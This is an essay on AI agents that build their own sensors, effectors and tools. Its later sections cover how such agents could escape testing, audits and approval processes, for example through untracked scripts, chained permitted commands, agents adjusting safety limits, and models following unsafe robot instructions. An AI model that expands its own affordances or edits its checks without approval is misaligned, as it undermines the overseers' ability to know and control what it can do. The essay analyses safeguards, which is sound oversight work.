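The list includes something that instruments alone don't provide, a sensory modality, although it doesn't mention building cameras or arms. Physicists need software to find the pattern in a neutrino detector's readings because nobody can see it by looking. A modality for those readings would do this processing inside the mind. It could not add information that the readings lack, but it could make the information much quicker to use. Yudkowsky points out that people can reason about how vision works, but not fast enough to see by reasoning.

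Language models trained on huge amounts of code arguably have something like this modality already. If so, their developers gave it to them, as other researchers gave GLM-5.2 its vision. An AI that could train new modalities for itself would have an advantage in perception over a person who reads an instrument's display, but the instrument would detect the same things for both.

### Could an AI build something that people never could?

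David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found quantum computing, argues that it could not. His argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* runs roughly like this:

1. Any change to physical objects is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. If anything else always prevented a certain change, that would be a regularity in nature, and so a law or a consequence of one.
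2. People can create new explanations without limit. Their brains are universal computers, which means that with enough time and memory they can carry out any computation that another computer can.
3. People can build whatever else they lack. If progress ever required two thumbs on each hand, they could make robots or gloves with two thumbs. (The Third Thumb comes close.)

So an AI could build no sensor or effector that people couldn't eventually build too. Deutsch tells Harris in *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016) that the reach of human knowledge and intentions on the physical world is unlimited, and he says the same of AIs and extraterrestrials, if they exist. In *The Deutsch Files II* (Naval, 2024), he says that visiting aliens' computers could be faster than ours and have more memory, "but that's it". He also writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) that technology can equalize both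 speed and memory.

He has in mind artificial general intelligences that create their own explanations. In 2019 he wrote that no existing program had any idea what it was doing or why, so on his account those programs would have had less reach than people. That description fits current agents less well. JARVIS, for example, worked out a plausible reason why its circuit lost part of a signal, though it used physics that people already knew.

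The second premise is the most doubtful. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suspected that some aspects of reality might be beyond the human brain. Deutsch says that if the problem is speed or memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If the problem is anything else, he argues, Rees is claiming that part of the world can't be explained at all, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural.

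Readers in the discussion object that human memory is finite, so some theories may be too large for anyone to hold in mind, and the limit on memory would then limit what people can understand. They also object that people can't wipe and reload their brains, so some built-in way of thinking might always constrain them. Another reader defends Deutsch, saying people can make more memory whenever they need it.

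Another objection is that carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. With an endless notebook and endless time, a person could follow the rules for calculating a gigantic number without understanding what the result meant. Even if the person and the notebook together understood it, the person alone might not. It also seems hard to confirm that people can explain everything, since they couldn't list the ideas they are unable to have.

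These objections weaken the claim about understanding more than the claim about building. People could build and test a detector that an AI had designed even if none of them could follow the design, much as IceCube's physicists rely on parts they don't understand. The AI would deserve credit for the design, but people would still have the instrument and could use it too.

Deutsch's argument therefore makes it plausible, though not certain, that people and AI systems have the same reach in principle, but it leaves out how long anything takes. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, distinguishes a mind's *direct reach*, the tasks it can do as it is, from its *indirect reach*, which also includes the tasks it could do by first creating other kinds of mind. Bostrom thinks that fast minds, large groups of minds and minds of higher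 quality have different direct reach but the same indirect reach. Deutsch's argument is about something like indirect reach, which is too slow to help somebody who needs an instrument by next month.

### Copying a sense and taking it back

An AI's clearest advantage is that it can copy a new sense. The parts that gave GLM-5.2 its vision have about 450 million parameters, which take up 900 megabytes at two bytes each, less than many films. Once one copy of GLM-5.2 has been fitted with these parts, every other copy can have the same vision, including whatever skill the training produced, as soon as it receives the file.

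People can copy instruments and manuals well, but not the skill that comes from practice. Anyone who wants the sense of direction that a north-pointing belt gives has to wear one for weeks. *Superintelligence 5* includes the ability to copy such skill among Bostrom's advantages of digital minds, which could be duplicated without limit, edited easily without damage and, in some cases, made to share memories.

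Physical parts are harder to copy. If a thousand instances of JARVIS's agent each wanted to make a circuit board, they would need a thousand benches or a long queue. Deutsch argues that an artificial general intelligence would also give up resources by copying itself, because the copy would need hardware to run on and a share of the original's possessions. Physical copies also differ slightly, as Bird and Layzell found with their transistors, so a calibration file from one device may be wrong for the next.

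Removing the new parts from GLM-5.2 would restore the old model exactly. A person can take off a robotic thumb, but the changes that training with it made in the brain may last longer. However, going back to an earlier version of a model also discards anything the model has learned since, unless the agent kept notes, and it doesn't repair a physical part that a robotic arm has already broken.

Exact copying has little to do with who built an AI's sensors. An AI whose developers had made every camera and arm for it could copy and restore its software just as easily, and so can a chess program that senses almost nothing. Exact copying looks like the all-or-nothing property that a difference in kind requires, since nobody can copy a trained brain, but it separates software in general from brains.

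### The same models in different bodies

New limbs are useful to an AI only if it can control them. Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in July (*Claude plays robotics*, 2026) by connecting twelve models from several companies to various bodies, most of them simulated. The bodies included a pendulum, a pair of pinball flippers, a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid.

The models controlled the bodies in four ways. In *direct control*, the model chose each small movement or force itself. In *code control*, it wrote a program that turned sensor readings into movements. It could also use trial and error to train a *policy*, a small neural network that controls the body, or give instructions to a policy that somebody else had trained.

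| Body | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, 29 joints | Code or a policy the model trained | No model got it to stand up from the floor |
| Four-legged robot, 12 joints | Direct control | Claude Opus 4.6 could keep it balanced but couldn't stand it up |
| Four-legged robot | Code control | The best Claude models kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, long enough to show stable balance |
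| Four-legged robot | Steering a ready-made walking policy | Claude Mythos Preview scored up to 54 out of 100 on 11 navigation tasks, and Opus 4.6 up to 40 |
| Robot arm | Direct control | Models completed 0 to 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove |

Combined scores across the bodies and control methods, excluding the navigation tasks, ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. Berman and colleagues conclude that the score depends as much on the body and the control method as on the model. A model that can write a decent program for a four-legged robot may fail when it has to move each joint itself.

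Much of the problem is speed. Controlling the legged robots directly would take about 83 commands a second. Without extra reasoning, the models produced 0.2 to 0.4 a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues got results only by pausing the simulation while the model worked out its next command. A large model uses so many steps for each command that the whole system can be far slower than a human reflex, even though Bostrom's list of digital advantages includes components ten million times faster than neurons.

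Writing code avoids this delay because the finished program, like a reflex, can react at full speed without calling the model. The agents in *RoboBuilder*, which ran on newer models, also wrote their motor programs in advance, and in three-quarters of the easiest tasks they produced a robot that worked on the real course.

The arm could not fall over, so the researchers let it run without pauses, and the models still failed nearly every task. They often reached the right object but seldom grasped it. They did much better when a ready-made policy called MolmoAct proposed movements that they could accept, change or replace. Even then, every model did worse on the 40 standard tasks than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview overrode it too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, the strongest models sometimes succeeded, Mythos Preview most often. A limb that comes with its own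 controller is therefore much easier for an AI to adopt, but the AI has to learn when to trust the controller.

Small additions to the models' senses had large effects. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor, a small red cross that they could move over the arm's camera image to find out what was at a given point and how far away it was. The cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate in direct control from 6% to 32% on a set of ten tasks. For the four-legged robot, a compass reading in degrees improved the results of every model tested. More elaborate aids, such as colouring the image by distance, mostly made no difference or made results slightly worse.

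The compass provides the same information as the north-pointing belt, but the models could use it immediately because the heading arrived as a number in their text input and they could already interpret compass headings. However, the researchers chose and supplied the compass, and they do not report any model detecting that it was disoriented and making one itself.

New aids also caused new mistakes. In tests with a real four-legged robot, the researchers drew a cross at the centre of the camera image. Opus 4.6 used it to correct its course down a hallway, but then wrongly classed a small bin to the left of the cross as out of the way when it was directly in front of the robot. The robot caught a leg in the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, steered towards its target's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped the robot. No model completed a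 lap of the office corridors using vision alone.

The models in the study are older than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and scores were already rising quickly from one generation to the next, so current models would probably score higher. Still, the study suggests that connecting an AI to a new body is easier than getting it to use that body well. The same model's ability varied enormously between bodies, and the best results came when people had supplied a controller for the new limbs. But once someone has made a good controller, every instance can use a copy of it.

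### An instrument in ten weeks

An AI might also have an advantage in how quickly it can make new parts. Suppose a laboratory needs ten weeks to produce a new instrument. It spends four weeks on the design, four on fabrication and two on calibration. An AI then does the design work s times faster, and the other steps stay the same. The total time in weeks is

T(s) = 4/s + 4 + 2

If s = 100, the design takes 0.04 weeks, or about seven hours, and the whole job takes 6.04 weeks. The laboratory saves almost four weeks, but the overall speed-up is only 10/6.04, or about 1.7. Making the design instantaneous would barely help further, because the other two steps still take six weeks. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

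| What gets faster | Design | Fabrication | Calibration | Total (weeks) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Design, 100 times | 0.04 | 4 | 2 | 6.04 | 1.7 |
| Design, 100 times; fabrication, 4 times | 0.04 | 1 | 2 | 3.04 | 3.3 |
| Design, 100 times; fabrication and calibration, 4 times | 0.04 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.54 | 6.5 |

These numbers are invented to illustrate why fast thinking alone doesn't produce new senses quickly. The real figures will vary greatly by instrument. Software such as a screenshot program has no fabrication step, so any time saved on design shortens the total time by nearly as much.

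JARVIS's circuit board and the *RoboBuilder* robots suggest that AI now shortens design more than any other step. Neither study measured how much faster the AI was than a competent human designer, so the factor of 100 is only an illustration.

AI has done less for fabrication. JARVIS spent more than half its time on heating and cooling, and a faster language model would not make solder paste set sooner. People still had to assemble the *RoboBuilder* robots. But a laboratory that runs without staff can work through the night and do several jobs at once, so it produces more devices each month, although each one may take as long as before.

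Calibration falls somewhere in between. Agents can help set up an instrument or explain a bad reading, but the instrument can't collect calibration data faster than the events it measures occur. Calibrating a detector for slow or rare events therefore takes a long time, whoever analyses the readings.

The example also assumes that the instrument works the first time. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with independent probability p, and a failure means starting again. The laboratory then needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected time is T/p. If p is one half, the original process takes 20 weeks on average, and the one with faster design takes about 12.

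Fast design could also raise p, because an AI can test many versions in simulation before anyone builds one. If p rose to 0.8, the expected time would fall to 6.04/0.8, or about 7.6 weeks, which is about 2.6 times faster than the original process. Fast design would then save time mainly by preventing failed builds. This works only if the simulator is accurate, and the first simulator in *RoboBuilder* was inaccurate.

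A laboratory with enough money could instead build several designs at once. If each of three designs independently has a probability p = 0.5 of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. This costs more but saves time, and people can do the same without AI.

### When a difference in speed becomes a difference in kind

Under Adler's threshold test, a difference of degree can produce a superficial difference in kind, and deadlines create such thresholds. If astronomers learn that a comet will pass in seven weeks, a laboratory that can have its instrument ready in six weeks will collect data that a laboratory needing ten weeks will miss.

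So a difference in speed can meet the test, even a small one, if the AI can meet a task's deadline and a person can't. But speed doesn't favour the AI in every task. A legged robot falls over if its commands come too slowly, and the models in the robotics study were too slow to control one directly. A person typing commands to 29 joints would be too slow as well, so both need a fast controller between themselves and the robot.

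A gap in speed can't show a radical difference, because speed comes in degrees and the threshold explains the result. Speed also doesn't reliably separate AI systems from people. Both laboratories in the comet example could be staffed entirely by people, with better machines in one than in the other. Or the slower laboratory could use the same AI for its design work and finish in six weeks. This is roughly what Deutsch means when he says technology can equalize speed.

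However, people can't match an AI's speed in every respect while making each decision themselves. If an AI could redesign a sensor, install it and act on its readings within a second, a person approving each change would be far too slow to compete. People could keep up only by handing those decisions to machines, as they already do with thermostats.

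## What changes for the people who oversee such a system?

People who oversee an AI agent usually assume that they know which tools it has, that the setup they tested is the one in use, and that they can read and check its instruments. An agent that builds its own sensors and effectors can make all three assumptions false. Most of the difficulty comes from how quickly and how often an agent can make new tools. Scientists and engineers also build new equipment, so people already have ways to deal with much of this difficulty.

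### Knowing which tools the system has

AI auditors use the term *available affordances* for the resources and opportunities a system has to influence the world, such as internet access or control of a robot arm. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) uses the idea to separate three meanings of "capability".

- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do if it had any affordances it needed.
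- *Contextual capabilities* are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has.
- *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with affordances it can obtain from its present situation.

Their example is a model that can't add two six-digit numbers. If it can browse the web, it can find an online calculator, so adding them is a reachable capability but not a contextual one.

Let B(A) be the set of things a system can do with affordances A, and let A₀ be the affordances it starts with. Then

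contextual capabilities = B(A₀)

reachable capabilities = the union of B(A) over every A the system can get to from A₀

absolute capabilities = the union of B(A) over every possible A

A safety test measures B only for the affordances that the testers provide. If they switch off internet access, they will find that the model can't look up a stranger's address, but it may be able to in the setup that customers use.

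Being able to build its own tools widens the gap between what an agent can do now and what it could do later. For example, a complete list of the tools developers gave the racing game agent would not have included the screenshot program it built. Overseers therefore need to know what an agent can make as well as what it has. Employers have the same problem with human programmers, who can also build new tools with a laptop.

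Before anyone in a laboratory relies on new apparatus, somebody normally registers it by reading the manual, checking that it is safe to connect and writing down its limits. Zhou and colleagues have a similar rule for JARVIS, the agent that built a circuit board. When a new machine is added to the bench, the agent may at first only identify it, connect to it and read its status. It can't move the machine until it has recorded the emergency stop, the limits and a safe resting position, and it may not assume any of these.

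The manual for a bought machine gives most of its limits. A machine the agent designed would have no manual, so somebody would have to find its limits by calculation and careful trials. JARVIS's rule that every new movement runs first at reduced speed, with a person at the emergency stop, would help here too. Engineers treat prototypes in much the same way.

The Model Hardware Standard is a more general way to record what each device can do. Anthropic released it as a research preview in August 2026 (Forlini, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists*, 2026). Each device gets a *driver*, software that accepts simple commands to read or set a value, such as a temperature. The user adds facts that aren't in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm, by writing them in plain language or answering an agent's questions. The driver then generates a reference file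 that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

In one of several pilot projects Anthropic describes, an agent at Carnegie Mellon University coordinated a pipetting robot, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras across three computers with incompatible interfaces. Experiments testing a range of doses ran about three times faster than before. At the quantum computing company QuEra, an agent developed a controller for lasers that must hold a very precise frequency. When a laser loses that frequency, the controller recovers it 99.3% of the time without human help, so about one loss in 140 still needs a person. Anthropic gives these figures for speed and reliability but none for how well the safety limits prevent harm, and it is still developing safety evaluations with its partners.

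QuEra's controller and a script that Claude wrote to align a laser are both self-built software. Claude moved the laser, watched the beam through a camera and repeated this until it could write a fixed procedure that ran as one command. If such a script works through the drivers, the drivers' limits still apply to each command it sends. But a series of permitted commands can do harm that no single command would. For example, a script might heat a liquid to an allowed temperature and then close a valve it is also allowed to close.

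The standard would cover an agent-designed physical device only if the device had a programmable interface and somebody supplied a driver. The agent would probably be the main source of facts about the device, so the reference file would be only as accurate as the agent's understanding of the device.

The number of tools is a more immediate problem. Reviewing the 776 programs that the agent in *CUAWright* saved, at ten minutes each, would take one person about 129 hours, or more than three working weeks. This problem doesn't depend on a difference in kind. A company whose staff wrote 776 small programs without telling anyone would have the same backlog, though the staff would probably take longer to create it.

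### Testing the setup that people will use

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, has detailed rules about what developers should test and when. The European Commission could enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) concerns only the most advanced models. Its drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on the same site.

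Three parts of the chapter concern tools directly.

- Developers must consider a model's affordances as a source of risk, including "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" and to physical systems.
- Their tests must match the way they expect people to use the model, "e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". Scaffolding is roughly what others call the harness.
- They must update their risk report if they have good reason to think that their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. One such reason is a material change in affordances, for example through "access to additional tools".

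Samwald and colleagues don't mention tools that a model makes for itself. The closest they come is listing the ability to "modify its own implementation environment" among the capabilities that can create risk. It is therefore unclear whether a new script counts as an additional tool. If every script did, the agent in *CUAWright* could have made its developer's report out of date hundreds of times, but if none did, the report would still count as current after an agent gave itself control of a new machine.

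The word "material" could let developers avoid retesting a model for every new script. They could test it with tool-making switched on and assess that ability as a whole. A script like those the testers had seen would then not count as a material change, while a script that connected the agent to a power station would. This fits the chapter fairly well, since it requires open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and tells developers to interpret its terms by their purpose. It is also more practical than retesting for every script, which an agent can write in a minute, since Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 working days for most safety tests.

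The deadlines cause another difficulty. A developer that deliberately changes a model on the market must update the report first. For other changes, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of them, but it may never learn of a self-built tool that exists only on a customer's computer. The chapter requires companies to gather information about affordances after release, which should help with widespread uses but could easily miss a single unusual device.

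Testing tools one at a time can also miss what they do together. A program that takes screenshots and a program that sends email may each be harmless, but an agent that has both can send a stranger pictures of its user's screen. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 1,023 possible combinations. Agents reach such numbers quickly, but an ordinary office computer has far more than ten programs, and nobody tests every combination of those either.

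Engineers usually handle changes by freezing a version, testing it, and testing again if anyone alters it. Bai and colleagues did this with the laboratory protocol their system wrote for making quantum dots. The system ran the protocol in a simulator that matched the pipetting robot's software, then recorded the file's *hash*, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. Changing even one character would produce a different hash, and the software in front of the robot would reject the altered protocol. The robot therefore runs only the protocol that passed the checks, but the agent can't improve it during a run without another review.

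A hash can confirm that a physical device's design file hasn't changed, but two parts printed from that file may still differ. Somebody has to inspect each copy, or at least a sample.

JARVIS shows why it can be reasonable to let an agent change its setup during a job. The application that controls its printer blocks printing on a board that isn't flat enough. Once the printer has drawn the circuit, the raised traces make the surface less even, so the agent relaxes the limit before it applies solder paste, then restores it before the next board. No person chooses these values. A bad choice here would probably spoil a board or damage a nozzle, but people wouldn't want the agent to control a limit that protects someone's hand. The agent wrote the device drivers and the programs that operate the machines, so overseers also need to know which parts of the safety code it can edit.

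In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave their agent much less freedom. The agent used an instrument that separates a chemical mixture and identifies its parts by mass to find which of 28 samples contained the most of a certain dye. A researcher first had to approve the goal, the measuring method, the amount of sample, the number of measurements and the samples the agent could use, and also had to switch the agent on. Within those limits the agent could work alone, and software checked every request before it reached the instrument.

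The software refused or delayed 12 of 465 tool calls. One was an attempt to take a measurement before the researcher had enabled the agent. The other 11 involved duplicate requests, a plan that already existed or a busy instrument. This is good evidence that the checks prevent mix-ups, but little evidence of how they would handle dangerous requests.

The human researcher made the only change that bypassed approval. About 20 minutes after approving the plan, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the limit from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved plan, so the new number went straight into the database. An agent that kept building new tools would need many such amendments. If approving them is slow or awkward, people will be tempted to bypass the process.

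Human tool users also create untested setups. A technician who replaces a worn part overnight, for example, leaves a machine that differs from the one that was tested. An agent can make such changes much more often, which is a reason to test its ability to make tools and to limit what those tools can reach.

### Reading and checking the instruments

People trust a bathroom scale because somebody compared it, or one of the same design, with known weights. This comparison is called *calibration*. A measurement is *traceable* if an unbroken series of calibrations connects it to an accepted standard, with a stated uncertainty at each step.

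A new self-built instrument has no such history. Its design may also be hard for people to understand, and in extreme cases such as the evolved radio, nobody specified how it works. People can still calibrate it, just as they can test a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water without knowing what is inside, but the calibration covers only the conditions they tested.

Suppose an agent has a supplied thermometer with an uncertainty of 0.1 degrees. It builds another and calibrates it against the first, then uses the new one to calibrate a third, and so on. If each comparison adds an independent uncertainty of 0.2 degrees, the uncertainty after k generations is

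u = √(0.1² + k × 0.2²)

The first self-built thermometer has an uncertainty of about 0.22 degrees, and the fifth about 0.46. Human laboratories have the same problem with copies of copies, and they solve it by recalibrating against a better standard. An agent could do this too if it has access to one and its overseers require it.

Overseers have more difficulty keeping their checks independent of the agent. If an agent designs a sensor, writes the test and interprets the results, one wrong assumption can affect all three. Zhou and colleagues reduced this risk by testing JARVIS's circuit board with both a simulator and an oscilloscope. At the frequencies the board was meant to let through, the two results agreed to within 0.05 decibels.

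That agreement makes a recording error in either instrument unlikely, but both used the same test head and cable. If the simulator was weakening the signal, as the agent suspected, the oscilloscope would have measured the weakened signal too. In the first run, the oscilloscope also captured only six of the 96 test frequencies because the agent's program didn't wait for it. The agent found this mistake in its log, and a later oscilloscope measurement agreed with the simulator again.

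Liu and colleagues checked their agent's conclusion more independently. The agent concluded that a signal came from the dye they wanted, and three chemists who examined the evidence found it consistent with that conclusion. The researchers then tested a pure sample of the dye, made by a published method, and the instrument gave the same signal. The sample also let them calibrate the readings. For the middling reactions, separate analysis with the manufacturer's software gave amounts of 7.4 to 8.2% of the best result, similar to the agent's 6.8 to 8.2%. The uncertainty of roughly 13% in each figure was too large to rank those reactions against one another.

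The agent has to put the readings from most self-built software sensors into a form that the model accepts, and overseers can usually open the same file. Anyone who doubts the agent's account of the racing game, for example, can look at the screenshots.

Bai and colleagues found that agents read documents and run code too fast for people to inspect continuously. In the chemistry experiment by Liu and colleagues, the researcher sent no messages for almost eight and a half hours, while the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. Bai and colleagues want the system to show people the assumptions and conflicting evidence that matter to a decision. That would save a lot of reading, but it relies on the agent to recognize what matters. In one of the Model Hardware Standard projects, Claude mistook errors caused by foam in the samples for software bugs, and researchers at the biotechnology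 company Genentech had to guide it to the real cause.

JARVIS keeps a log that people can check afterwards. Before any physical action whose result is uncertain, the agent must write down its goal, plan, expected result, stopping condition and the state of the bench, and the software blocks the action until it does. The software then saves the complete output, and the agent records whether the attempt succeeded. Every fact in the agent's records is also labeled with its origin, such as a measurement or a page in a manual.

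A record of both the system's prediction and the sensor's output is more than most human laboratories write down. A reviewer can easily find surprises by comparing the two. The comparison is less useful if the same mistake lies behind the prediction and the sensor, since they would then agree. A scientist who builds and tests a detector alone can make that kind of mistake too, and the usual remedy is for someone else to repeat the measurement with different equipment.

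### Which safeguards would cover a self-built device?

Most of these safeguards would cover an agent's new script better than a new physical device.

| Safeguard | A script the agent wrote | A physical device the agent designed |
|---|---|---|
| Model Hardware Standard's drivers and limits | Cover each command it sends through a driver | Apply only if the device has a programmable interface and a driver with correct limits |
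| JARVIS's log | Covers its physical actions | Covers making and using the device |
| JARVIS's rule for new machines | Doesn't apply | Applies if people treat the device as a machine |
| *Self-Building Labs*' speed limits, force sensors and stop control | Cover the robots it moves | Cover robots that handle the device |
| *Self-Building Labs*' hash | Prevents changes after review | Can protect the design file but not the object |
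| Liu and colleagues' approved limits | Cover requests to the instrument | Block the device until a person adds it to the system |

The safety controls in *Self-Building Labs* mostly concern movement. Operators can stop the whole experiment through a separate control, the software limits the robots' speed, and force sensors trigger a stop after unexpected contact. These controls would help if an arm pushed the system's printed vial holder too hard, but they could miss a failure caused by heat. The holder is made of polylactic acid, a common printing plastic that softens at about 60°C, so it could sag in a hot experiment while every robot stayed within its limits. A chemist or a check of the material would have to catch that risk.

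JARVIS uses a simulation to check the holders that the agent designed for its own bench. The simulation calculates how the aluminium parts expand and bend when the printer heats them, and whether the stress stays within what the metal can bear. The agent also keeps a record of larger design choices and the options it rejected. These are useful engineering checks, within the usual limits of a simulation.

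Liu and colleagues take the strictest approach, because a person must connect and approve a new instrument before it can take part. Their checks test whether a request is within the approved limits, but not whether the experiment is hazardous. They never had to use the emergency stop during the experiment, so its performance in a real emergency is unknown.

None of these safeguards should depend on the model refusing a dangerous request. Bai and colleagues cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions. Limits in separate software or in the hardware will still work if the model makes a bad decision, as long as the agent can't change them.

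### New rules or existing ones?

The argument for new rules starts with who decides to add a tool. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing any decision that expands an AI system's affordances, and Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* likewise gives auditors a role at each proposed change. This works when a company plans to connect its model to the internet, but when an agent writes itself a new tool mid-task, there is usually no proposal for an auditor to examine. Rules for laboratory equipment have a similar gap because they tend to rely on a manufacturer to supply a manual and answer for the design.

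On this view, the rules should name self-built tools. They might require an agent to register each new physical device, have someone else calibrate its sensors, and wait for approval before connecting it to anything outside the laboratory.

The opposing argument is that a device's danger depends little on who designed it. A thermometer that an agent built is less dangerous than a powerful laser it bought. Companies already have procedures for approving software changes, and laboratories have them for new equipment. The EU's code already treats tools and physical systems as sources of risk. Its chairs also asked the EU's AI Office to keep adding guidance as the technology develops, so officials could explain how the code applies to self-built tools without writing a new one.

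The second argument is stronger on what the rules should require. Testing, calibration and approval are the right remedies for a self-built device, and special rules for such devices could give a more dangerous bought device less scrutiny. But the first argument is right that these requirements may not apply when they should, since many of them depend on a person noticing a change. Existing rules could mostly fix this by basing approval on a tool's effects. An agent could write scripts freely inside a setup that people had tested with tool-making switched on. It would need approval before controlling a new kind of machine, accessing a new kind of private information or changing a safety limit, whether it had built the tool itself or found it online.

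A new rule would be easier to justify if an agent attached a new input to its own model, which no published agent has done. The readings could then reach the model as lists of numbers that people can't interpret, with no picture or text file to open. Overseers could still require the agent to save the raw signal and a readable version, and could test the sensor on known cases. They would need to set the saving requirement before the agent built the sensor, because they can't check a signal that nobody saved.
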